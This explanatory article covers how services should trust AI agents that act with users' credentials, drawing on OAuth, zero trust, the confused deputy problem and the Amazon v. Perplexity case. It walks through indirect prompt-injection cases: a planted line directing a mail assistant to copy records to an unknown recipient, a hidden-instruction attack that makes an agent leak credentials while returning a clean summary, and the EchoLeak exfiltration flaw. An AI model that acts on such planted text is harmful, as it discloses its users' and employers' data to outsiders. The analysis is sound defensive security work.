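# Trust models for AI agents that act as authenticated clients for their users

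## What it means for an AI agent to log in for someone else

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search files or send mail. Many of these tools access a person's accounts, so the agent has to present credentials that the person's services accept. It then becomes an authenticated client, meaning that its requests carry valid proof that someone has given it access. A trust model is the set of rules a service uses to decide what such a client may do. These rules are hard to write because, after the agent logs in, text that neither the person nor the service has approved can influence its actions.

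Suppose Maria's assistant can read her mailbox and her company's files and send mail from her account. She asks it to summarise a set of approved records and send the summary to Alice, a contact at a partner firm. While gathering material, the assistant opens a document with a line requesting a copy for Bob, whom Maria has never mentioned. This example follows one in Zhou and Zhang's (2026) *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of methods for keeping agents within the limits their users set.

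If the line about Bob changes what the assistant does, it is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that changes the model's behavior. An injection is direct when it arrives in the instructions someone types to the model, and indirect when it is in material the model fetches, as here. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has separate questions on how to prevent injections and how to limit the damage once one has succeeded. A mail service can do little to prevent injections, since it runs neither the model nor the document store, but it can limit some of the damage.

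Most of the vocabulary for such cases is much older than language models. A principal is a person, program or organisation to which a system assigns permissions and actions. Maria is a principal, but whether the assistant should also count as one is disputed. Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether that requester may do the particular thing it asks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already distinguished the two. Maria's password establishes her identity, but whether a summary of company records may go to Bob is a separate authorisation decision.

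Maria gives the assistant a grant, which is the part of a user's authority that passes to an agent, along with its conditions. Her grant lets the assistant read the approved records, summarise them and send the summary to Alice. Her employer's policies also limit the grant, since she cannot pass on authority she lacks. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive action or of a wider grant. If the assistant had asked whether Bob should have a copy and Maria had said yes, her answer would have been an approval, and it would have added Bob to the grant as a recipient. Least privilege is the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Under it, the assistant would have access only to the approved records and could write only to Alice. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, and that the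 presence of a tool shows only what an agent can invoke. Maria's grant covers email only to Alice, even though the assistant's mail tool can reach any address.

### An ordinary OAuth authorisation

A grant usually reaches a service through OAuth, a standard that gives an application limited access to a person's account without the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with the earlier practice of sharing passwords with applications. Applications stored their users' passwords, typically in clear text. They gained far broader access than they needed, and users could not limit how long it lasted or which data it covered. To revoke one application's access, a user had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

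With OAuth, the client uses an access token instead of the user's password. It presents this digital credential with each request to show what it is allowed to do. Maria is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, and the mail service is the resource server. An authorisation server authenticates Maria and issues the tokens. The same company may run both servers on one machine.

1. The assistant opens Maria's browser at the authorisation server. The link carries the assistant's client identifier, the permissions it wants, and the address to which the browser should return.
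2. The authorisation server authenticates Maria, for instance by her password, and shows her the permissions. She agrees or declines. The assistant never handles the password.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes.
4. The assistant sends the code to the authorisation server, identifies itself as the client to which the code belongs, and receives an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, with which it can later obtain new access tokens.
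5. The assistant attaches the access token to its requests to the mail service. The service checks the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

Maria takes part only in the second step. Everything the assistant does afterwards depends on that one decision until the token expires, or for much longer if there is a refresh token.

At that step, Maria agrees to a list of scopes, which are labels in the token for the kinds of operation it permits. Google publishes fourteen for Gmail. The assistant needs two of them, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, which Maria sees as "View your email messages and settings" and "Send email on your behalf". The company's files require further scopes from whatever service holds them. None of the fourteen Gmail scopes limits who can receive mail, including the few that apply only while the user is interacting with an add-on. Google advises developers to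 choose the narrowest scope that will do. Its *Restricted scope verification* gives the example of an app that only sends occasional mail, which should not request full access to the mailbox. Maria's assistant could follow that advice and still have permission to write to Bob, because the narrowest scope that lets it email Alice unprompted also lets it email everyone else.

The token itself can take several forms. Hardt leaves the format open, and many tokens are opaque strings that mean something only to the servers. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardises a readable kind, a signed set of named fields. Maria's would look roughly like this, with the one-hour lifetime that Hardt uses in a sample response:

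| Field | Content | Maria's token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the server that issued the token | her authorisation server |
| `sub` | the resource owner | Maria's account identifier |
| `client_id` | the application that obtained the token | the assistant |
| `aud` | the service that may accept the token | the mail service |
| `iat`, `exp` | times of issue and expiry | 09:00 and 10:00 |
| `jti` | an identifier for this token | a unique string |
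| `scope` | permitted kinds of operation | read mail, send mail |

The application does appear alongside Maria, but its `client_id` identifies only the registered software, not a particular run of it. Proposals for tokens that name both the user and the agent are meant to close this gap.

Under Bertocci's profile, the mail service must follow exact rules to check that the credential is an access token, that its signature matches the authorisation server's keys, that the issuer is the expected one, that the token was meant for this service, and that it has not expired. The service should then use the scope "in combination with any other contextual information available" to decide whether to allow the call, but the standard does not define how. Whether Bob is a permitted recipient is part of that second decision. OAuth does not prevent a mail service from comparing each recipient with a list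 of permitted ones, but a token like Maria's does not supply the list.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that agents use to find and call tools and data sources. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, but a server that requires it acts as the OAuth resource server, and the agent's application acts as the OAuth client. The client sends its token with every HTTP request, and the server must reject any token meant for another service.

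### Where an agent departs from an ordinary client

In this flow, an agent is a client application like any other. South (2025) starts from that premise in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body. South judges that existing OAuth frameworks work well for simple cases, such as an assistant using a company's internal tools while the user is present. All five steps above work unchanged for Maria's assistant. An agent differs from other clients in how it chooses the requests it sends once it has the token.

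Hardt illustrates OAuth with a printing service that fetches a person's photographs from a photo-sharing site. The service's developer wrote its sequence of calls in advance: list the album, download the chosen pictures, print them. The service treats a photograph's caption as data, so no caption can change what it does unless the program has a bug. The scope for reading photographs may well permit more than the service ever does, such as copying the entire collection. A user who consents to such a client in effect consents to a fixed program, whose code sets limits that the scope does not.

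An agent largely lacks that second set of limits. Booth and colleagues describe a system that takes in instructions, uses them to gather further context from other resources, processes the results, possibly takes some action, and returns a response. It may repeat this loop many times. Maria's assistant reads her request, calls a file search, reads the results, looks up Alice in the company directory, drafts the summary, and calls the mail tool with a recipient and a body. Its developer wrote the tools, but the model composed this sequence one call at a time. By the last call, the model's input included Maria's sentence, the records, the directory entry and the line about Bob. According to Zhou and Zhang, conventional distributed systems fix control flow, the order in which a program's operations run, in code and keep it separate from untrusted data, while agents build it at run time from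 natural-language context that mixes instructions with observations.

A model may ignore the line about Bob, but that depends on the model and the occasion, and the mail service cannot tell from the token whether it did.

An assistant forbidden to act on anything it reads would be useless, because it needs the directory to learn Alice's address. In Zhou and Zhang's analysis, the assistant may use the directory entry to identify a recipient whom Maria has already permitted, but it may not use the line in the document to add a new one. Both reach the model as retrieved text, and both are relevant to the task.

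Maria's instructions are also less definite than they would be with an ordinary client. South notes that conventional software works from button clicks, form submissions and menu selections, which clearly record what the user wanted. An agent has to interpret sentences, scanned documents, voice recordings or a long email thread forwarded with a brief instruction. Here, the assistant has to work out which records Maria means by "the approved records". If she had written only "please handle this" and forwarded a thread in which a colleague mentioned Bob, reasonable people could disagree about whether she had authorised a copy to him. Least privilege becomes harder to apply for the same reason. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable when an organisation deploys it.

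OAuth lets a client start with limited permissions and request more later. Under MCP's rules, a server can refuse a request that lacks the necessary scope and state which scope it requires. The client can then ask the user to grant it. This helps when an assistant that can only read mail tries to send some. It doesn't help with Bob, because the assistant already has every scope it needs to message him.

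### The request to mail Bob

Suppose the assistant acts on the line. The mail service receives a request to send the summary to Bob, with Maria's token attached. The token's signature is valid, its issuer and audience are correct, it expires in forty minutes, and its scope covers sending mail. The service would receive the same request if Maria had told the assistant to include Bob, if a colleague had typed the line years ago as a routine distribution note, if an outsider had planted it to obtain the records, or if the model had picked the wrong address. The service can't distinguish these cases because it has no access to the document or to Maria's conversation with the assistant. Stronger authentication would not help, because the assistant really is Maria's in every case.

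If an outsider did plant the line, the assistant has become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can use. Even a zero-trust design, which grants no access on the basis of network location or earlier checks, would need more than this token to judge the request. The outcome may not alert Maria, since Alice receives her summary either way. Zhou and Zhang warn that completing a task successfully does not show that the agent stayed within its user's authority. Revoking the token will not recall the message once it has reached Bob.

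The service could refuse all requests from agents, but that would also block Alice's copy, since it differs from Bob's only in the address. If the service treated the agent as Maria, Bob would get the records. There are several options between these two. The service could require a grant that Maria made to the agent by name. The decision could instead be left to a gateway, a component outside the agent that receives its requests and allows, changes or refuses them. Permission could also depend on Maria's task and where Bob's name came from, or on evidence of how reliably this agent behaves. Five views of the agent have developed from these options, and they differ on what the service, or something in front of it, should do with a correctly authenticated request to mail Bob.

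## Why a valid login and a network boundary are not enough

In security engineering, a component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy of the whole system. It is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it will behave as the policy needs. A component can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. Maria's assistant became trusted when she agreed to its scopes, because the confidentiality of her mail and her company's records then depended on what it sent. But her consent provided no evidence that it would cope well with a stray line in a document.

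A client becomes trusted when it logs in successfully or, in many companies, when it connects from inside the office network. It is a mistake to assume that a trusted client is also trustworthy. The best-known account of this mistake is about a compiler.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

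1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used. They made the compiler write these to a file in SYSX, and gave it a licence to write files in that directory.
3. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
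5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy has trouble finding the faulty part. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused anything in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the code before that directory had a name, and some users might have had legitimate access to it. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy thinks the output code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when they added the licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

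Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote debugging output on the user's authority and statistics on the authority of its licence, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the call covered only authority over files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The same idea reappears in the view that permission should follow the task and the data.

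*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the condition that made the accident possible ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone permitted to enter. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the system grants or refuses the request based on whose program it is. The program never indicates which of its permissions it means to use, or why.

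The request to mail Bob matches the Tymshare story almost part for part:

| At Tymshare | In Maria's case |
|---|---|
| the compiler | the assistant |
| the licence to write in SYSX | the token with permission to send mail |
| the statistics file, for which the compiler had its licence | Alice's copy, for which the assistant has its token |
| the user who supplied the name BILL | the author of the line about Bob |
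| the operating system, which checked the licence | the mail service, which checks the token |
| the loss of the billing records | the disclosure of the summary |

The assistant's authority has much the same effect as ambient authority, such as Unix permissions, although it is not strictly ambient because the assistant presents a credential with each request. A single token covers every possible recipient, and the application around the model attaches it automatically, so the model chooses a tool and an address but never which authority to use.

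The assistant's case is harder for two reasons. The Tymshare user supplied BILL through a field meant for file names, and a programmer could have listed all such fields, but an agent can pick up an address from anything it reads. Tymshare's repair also relied on the program choosing the right authority for each write. The compiler could do this because it produced statistics and debugging output for different purposes. To do the same, the assistant would have to determine whether Maria's sentence or the document had led it to Bob, but the model composes its request from both together. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's article on Hardy's problem, predicts that agents will multiply such confusable deputies at superhuman rates.

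### From the perimeter to zero trust

Tymshare's operating system at least checked which program was making a request. For decades, company networks relied on a cruder check of where the request came from. Perimeter defence puts firewalls between an internal network and the internet, and lets machines on the inside reach most internal services. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, repeat the common comparison to a medieval castle, where anyone who crosses the drawbridge can go anywhere inside. They accept that the model works well enough while all employees work in the company's buildings. It fails as staff move around with many kinds of device and companies rent cloud services. It also does little to stop an intruder who has already got in.

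BeyondCorp was Google's project to do without a privileged internal network. Google started it after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated 2009 attack, according to Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. In their example, an engineer opens an internal code-review tool, whether from a café or her desk. A proxy in front of the tool receives a certificate from her laptop and sends her to a login page, which returns a token identifying her. On every request, the proxy then checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company-managed device in good standing, and that she and the laptop each have a high enough trust level. The laptop's level may drop if it lacks a recent operating-system update, and the engineer's may change if she connects from a new place.

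*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned this approach into general guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It illustrates the weakness of a network perimeter with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource and assumes that an attacker is already on the network. Rose and colleagues also warn against "implied trustworthiness", the assumption that once someone has logged in, all their later requests are equally valid. This warning fits agents well, since Maria's assistant logs in once and then sends requests that nobody had planned when it logged in.

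The guidance has seven tenets. Rose and colleagues call them the ideal goal and accept that a given strategy may not fully implement all of them. The table shows how each tenet applies to the request to mail Bob.

| Tenet | Applied to the request to mail Bob |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect | Holds. The document store, the directory and the mail service all count. |
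| Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | Holds, but the line about Bob can arrive over an encrypted connection from an approved store. |
| Grant access to each resource separately, for one session, with the least privilege the task needs | Holds in principle. Someone has to express the task in a form that the service can check. |
| Decide by a changing policy that weighs identity, application, device, behaviour and surroundings | Holds in form. Most of the suggested evidence describes a person, a device or software with regular habits. |
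| Monitor the integrity and security of all devices and applications | Holds, but the assistant's software can be intact and fully updated when it writes to Bob. |
| Authenticate and authorise before access, and again as circumstances change | Logging in again would confirm the same assistant. A fresh authorisation could help if a new recipient triggered it. |
| Collect as much information as possible and use it to improve security | Holds, provided the records include what the assistant read before it acted. |

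### Where the evidence runs out

Zero trust already accounts for software. Rose and colleagues define the subject of an access decision as a combination of user, application and device, and they explicitly include applications that request information by themselves. They also describe something like the confused deputy in programs that manage network security. An attacker who can interact with such a program might trick it into performing a task that the attacker has no right to perform. Agents are difficult for zero-trust systems because of the evidence these systems usually use to make access decisions.

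NIST's draft guide *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists typical criteria for granting access: the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location, and whether the user's behaviour is consistent. The request to mail Bob could satisfy all of them. Maria's role allows her to write to people outside the company. If the assistant runs in its developer's data centre, the device and location checks assess a well-kept server and provide no information about Maria. The sensitive material is the summary in the message body, but the resource that the mail service protects is a mailbox. Maria probably writes to someone new most weeks, so a message to Bob would be consistent with her usual behaviour.

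Valenzuela reaches the same conclusion from practice in *The Agent Identity Problem*, an article for the security-training organisation SANS. Defenders learn to check the user, the device, the source of the connection and the resource, but a subverted agent can pass all four checks. He describes an agent that summarises a vendor's contract containing hidden instructions. The agent sends out the credentials it holds and returns a clean summary, and the security team sees no alert. Valenzuela performs this attack live in his talks, which shows that it is possible but not how often it happens.

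Behavioural monitoring only partly fills the gap. Rose and colleagues expect it to catch compromised accounts whose access patterns depart from the normal, but this requires a stable idea of normal. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that older defences rely on behaviour that designers can model in advance, so that a deviation is a potential violation. A payroll program that suddenly contacts a new server is therefore suspicious, but an agent can do the same because its user gave it a new task. Monitoring can still detect an assistant that copies a whole mailbox overnight, but a single email to an unfamiliar address is well within the assistant's ordinary variation.

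Zero trust is still useful here. If the assistant tried to open the payroll system, which Maria has no permission to use, a zero-trust design would refuse, and an intruder who controlled the assistant could not use it to move freely through the network. But Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. For example, an attacker with a human-resources employee's credentials and company laptop may still get into the employee database. Bob's copy is a case of this kind, since the account is allowed to send mail.

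### The reply that zero trust already covers this

Defenders of zero trust can answer that companies have applied the principle badly. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of least-privilege decisions for each request, and Google's proxy repeated its checks on every request in 2014. iboss' *What is Zero Trust?*, a security vendor's guide, quotes a NIST planning paper in which a session can be as small as a single operation. On this reading, a mail service that accepts messages for an hour on the basis of one token has not adopted zero trust. Valenzuela takes this position and would put a proxy between the agent and its tools to compare every action with a list of permitted actions that the company writes when it deploys the agent. If the list covers reading documents, drafting replies and returning summaries, the proxy blocks an attempt to post credentials to an outside address,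 whatever instructions the agent has received.

The reply is right about when to decide. It also rebuts the idea that agents require a wholly new philosophy of security, because Maria's case calls for judging the present request without credit for an earlier login. But checking more often adds little if each check uses the same facts. A mail service that examined Maria's token before every message would find it valid every time, whether the message was going to Alice or to Bob. Valenzuela's list would stop the theft of credentials, because no summarising agent needs to send them anywhere. It would not obviously stop the copy to Bob, because sending summaries is what the company deployed the assistant to do. Tran and colleagues make the general point that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot prevent it from telling an approved one too much.

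The guidance is also less strict than its defenders suggest. Rose and colleagues allow a requester to have been evaluated "sometime recently", and they exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing services from the tenets because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders, though they allow some zero-trust rules for registered customers. Maria's employer can decide what her assistant may send and to whom if she uses its mail system, but a public mail provider knows neither her task nor her employer's rules. The principle still holds, but a company that follows it faithfully has to find out what the task was and what shaped the request, and the tenets don't explain how.

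### Two cases from 2025

Two incidents from 2025 show different ways that valid access can go wrong. In August, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat product owned by the software firm Salesloft. The tokens gave access to Drift customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own clients. The attackers exported data from hundreds of these accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud-service keys. The tokens and their permissions were genuine, but Salesforce's systems had no effective check on whether the party presenting a token was really Drift, or whether a chat product would need such large exports.

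The other case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and files. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June. Copilot had legitimate access to whatever its user could read, and an email from an outsider could make it send some of that material outside the company without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so the case is evidence of a weakness but not of actual losses. The system lacked a check on whether text from an outside sender could influence where internal data went.

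Better authentication would have helped only in the Drift case. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own machines, someone who stole the tokens could not have used them directly. That restriction would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the software with access was authorized to have it.

### Five questions in place of one

"Is Maria's assistant trusted?" is therefore a poor question, because it can mean two things: whether anyone depends on the assistant, which has been true since she consented, or whether the assistant deserves that dependence, which may change from one request to the next. Five narrower questions distinguish the failures in the cases above.

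| Question | Answer for the mail to Bob | What Maria's token contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | one run of Maria's assistant | the name of the registered application, which a stolen copy would also carry |
| For whom? | Maria | her account identifier |
| Under what grant? | use the approved records and send a summary to Alice | the kinds of operation and the expiry time, without the records or the recipient |
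| Under whose influence? | Maria's and the document author's | nothing |
| Does this action fall within the task? | no | nothing |

A valid credential fully establishes only whom the agent acts for. It partly establishes who is acting and under what grant, and a more detailed token could improve both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) draws a related distinction between access control, which governs what data a program may reach, and action control, which governs, at the moment the program acts, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. Maria's token controls actions only coarsely.

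Whether an outsider influenced an action and whether the action belongs to the task are separate questions. Outside influence is often harmless, as when the company directory supplies Alice's address. An action can also fall outside the task with no outsider involved, for instance if the model confuses two people called Alice. Tran and colleagues note that agents may disclose information in the wrong setting, or do more than their users asked, even when they are operating as intended. A filter that caught every planted instruction would miss those errors. A strict list of recipients would catch the copy to Bob regardless of why the assistant tried to send it, but it could not stop a planted line from changing the summary Alice receives.

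Mail services have always left both of these questions to the person sending the message. If a caller tricked Maria into writing to Bob herself, her provider would deliver the message, and few people would blame its access controls. Anyone who wants the service to do more when her assistant sends the same message has to explain why the assistant should be trusted less than Maria.

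## The view that the agent counts as the user

On the simplest view, the assistant should be trusted as much as Maria herself. It is a tool she runs, like her browser, so a message it sends is her message. If she may open a file or write to Bob, so may the assistant, and the mail service needs no more information about the assistant than about her keyboard.

People who hold this view compare agents with software that people already use to visit websites. Web engineers have long called a browser a "user agent" because it requests and displays pages for a person. A screen reader does more. It turns a page into speech, lets a blind person operate the buttons and forms, and can skip much of what the page's designer hoped visitors would see. Few people think a shop should be able to turn away a blind customer for using one, and supporters of this view argue that a service likewise should not be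 able to shut out a customer for using an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity has made this case in public and in court. Its spokesman Jesse Dwyer, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, defended the right of internet users "to choose whatever AI they want".

The view also has the practical advantage of working today without any change by the service. OAuth requires a service to run an authorisation server, define scopes and offer an interface for programs. A local clinic's booking site may have none of these, but an agent that can use its login page can still book Maria an appointment.

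Security engineers call it impersonation when an agent acts with the user's own credentials, so that the service identifies only the user. The term does not imply that the agent is deceiving the user, who has usually asked it to act this way.

### Browser sessions and local accounts

Impersonation has two common forms. In the first, an agent works inside a browser where the user has already logged in. When Maria signs in to her webmail, the service gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to later requests so that she doesn't have to sign in again. An agent built into the browser clicks and types in the same window, and the browser attaches the same cookie to the resulting requests, so Maria never has to tell the agent her password.

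Perplexity's Comet browser works this way. A federal appeals court's opinion on the product, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes how Comet's agent, the Assistant, handles a user's request to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer makes all the requests to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and this fact decided the appeal.

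Other agents keep the user's login details. Amazon says Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026, appears to capture and store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Such storage should make it harder for a planted instruction to extract a password, but the agent can still do whatever the password allows.

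The second form is a local agent, a program that runs on Maria's computer under her user account. People use such agents to write software or build spreadsheets. A local agent has ambient authority over everything her account can open, so an agent she asks to build a spreadsheet can also read her tax records and any server keys she has saved.

In both forms, the service gets less information than it would from an OAuth token. Maria's token in the earlier example at least named the assistant's registered application and covered only reading and sending mail. Her browser session doesn't identify the application, and it would also let the assistant delete her mailbox or set up a rule that forwards everything to Bob. Maria can switch the assistant off, but the mail service cannot revoke the assistant's access without revoking hers, because the two share one session.

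### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of the view began as a dispute over Perplexity's browser, Comet. Before its release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, and it repeated this after the launch. In a letter dated 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued within days.

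Amazon's case against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the relevant part of the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, costing Amazon at least $5,000 within a year.

The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each site to identify its name and version. Perplexity chose not to use a string showing that an AI agent was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had designed Comet to make the agent's activity appear to come from Google Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon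 first identified and blocked the Assistant.

Perplexity's legal defence relied on the tool view. It argued that "access" means gaining entry to a computer system, and that no Perplexity computer had entered Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop's website. It also argued that any intent behind the Assistant's actions belonged to the user, since software has no intent of its own.

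Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously and, in Perplexity's own words, "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers tell it what to do next. Both descriptions of Comet are accurate, since the user sets the task and Perplexity's model chooses the steps, but the comparison with a browser covers only the user's part.

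In March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon, though she had indicated it was a close call. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, her preliminary injunction, which applied while the case continued, required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then put it on hold.

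On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which Smith reads to mean a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user therefore accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity does not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The judges also applied the rule that courts should resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for assisting Perplexity's access.

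The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, but the judges considered a worse shopping experience an abstract harm. They were also unsure how far users who had chosen to use the Assistant would hold it responsible. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The judges still accepted that the evidence gave some support to the idea that the Assistant could introduce security risks. Their finding concerns only the evidence in this lawsuit.

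### What the courts have said about permission

In the August opinion, the court concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon at all. A CFAA claim depends on who accessed the computer and whether that party had authorisation, so the judges did not need to decide whether a customer could authorise Perplexity's access over Amazon's objection.

An older Ninth Circuit case reached the opposite conclusion on authorisation. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks and, with its users' consent, caused messages to go out through Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and in 2016 the court held it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, takes the case to mean that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have willingly shared their credentials.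 Smith distinguishes the case without overruling it, noting that the earlier court assumed, without analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook.

| Decision | Who accessed the service? | Was the user's permission enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, 2016 | Power, by assumption | No, once Facebook had told Power to stop |
| District court, March 2026 | Perplexity, through Comet | Probably not |
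| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | The user, with the Assistant as a tool | Not decided |

The court also says it is not setting out a general law of AI agents. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as harm the Assistant causes, and whether different facts could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access. In a footnote, the court adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Supporters of the tool view can therefore cite the ruling for the claim that the customer is the one using the site, but not for a right to bring any tool, because a shop's contract with the customer may forbid agents.

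Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month Amazon changed its approach and began blocking Muse, showing customers a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions of use they had agreed to. It also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin points out that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law.

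Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had trimmed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go forward (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case remains open, and Amazon may try to prove the surviving claims.

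Amazon has commercial as well as security interests at stake. Perplexity has said that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon sells more than $68 billion of advertising and has its own shopping agent. By December it was in talks with Meta about admitting Muse, and the talks centred on search results and ads, according to a Fortune report summarised in AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency*. These commercial interests strengthen the case for the tool view, since a service that is allowed to refuse any agent can use security as a pretext for refusing a competitor, though Amazon's security objections could still be valid.

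### Accountability under a shared login

NIST, which has no retail business to protect, states those objections most directly. Its post *Back to the Future*, by two of its identity specialists, notes that ever since passwords began, security professionals have told people not to share credentials. It says that giving credentials to agents has nevertheless quickly become common, though it gives no figures.

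The first problem with this view is accountability. If Bob receives the company's records, the mail log will list Maria as the sender, just as it would if she had sent them herself. An investigator would need the agent's own records to tell the difference, and those may be held by its developer or stored on Maria's laptop, if they exist at all.

Shared credentials also weaken non-repudiation, the assurance that someone who took an action cannot later plausibly deny it. Banks and hospitals depend on this. Once customers commonly let agents use their logins, a customer who disputes a transfer can say that the agent made it, and the bank can no longer refute her by showing that the session was valid. An honest customer may also be unable to prove that she never asked for the transfer.

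The remaining objection is that agents get overly broad access. NIST raises it especially about local agents, which can reach everything the user's account can and may act without the user's full understanding or consent. Local deployment also makes it hard for a company to keep a central register of its agents, and it encourages people to leave long-lived credentials in files. For people who run agents on their own machines, the post suggests a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access. Sandboxing already departs from the tool view, because it gives the agent less access than its user has.

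A supporter could answer that Maria chose the tool and should bear the risk, as she would if she hired a careless assistant. This argument is reasonable when the loss is hers. If an agent buys her the wrong kettle, she can return it and stop using the agent. The argument is less persuasive for the summary, because the records belong to her employer, which may not know that she uses an agent.

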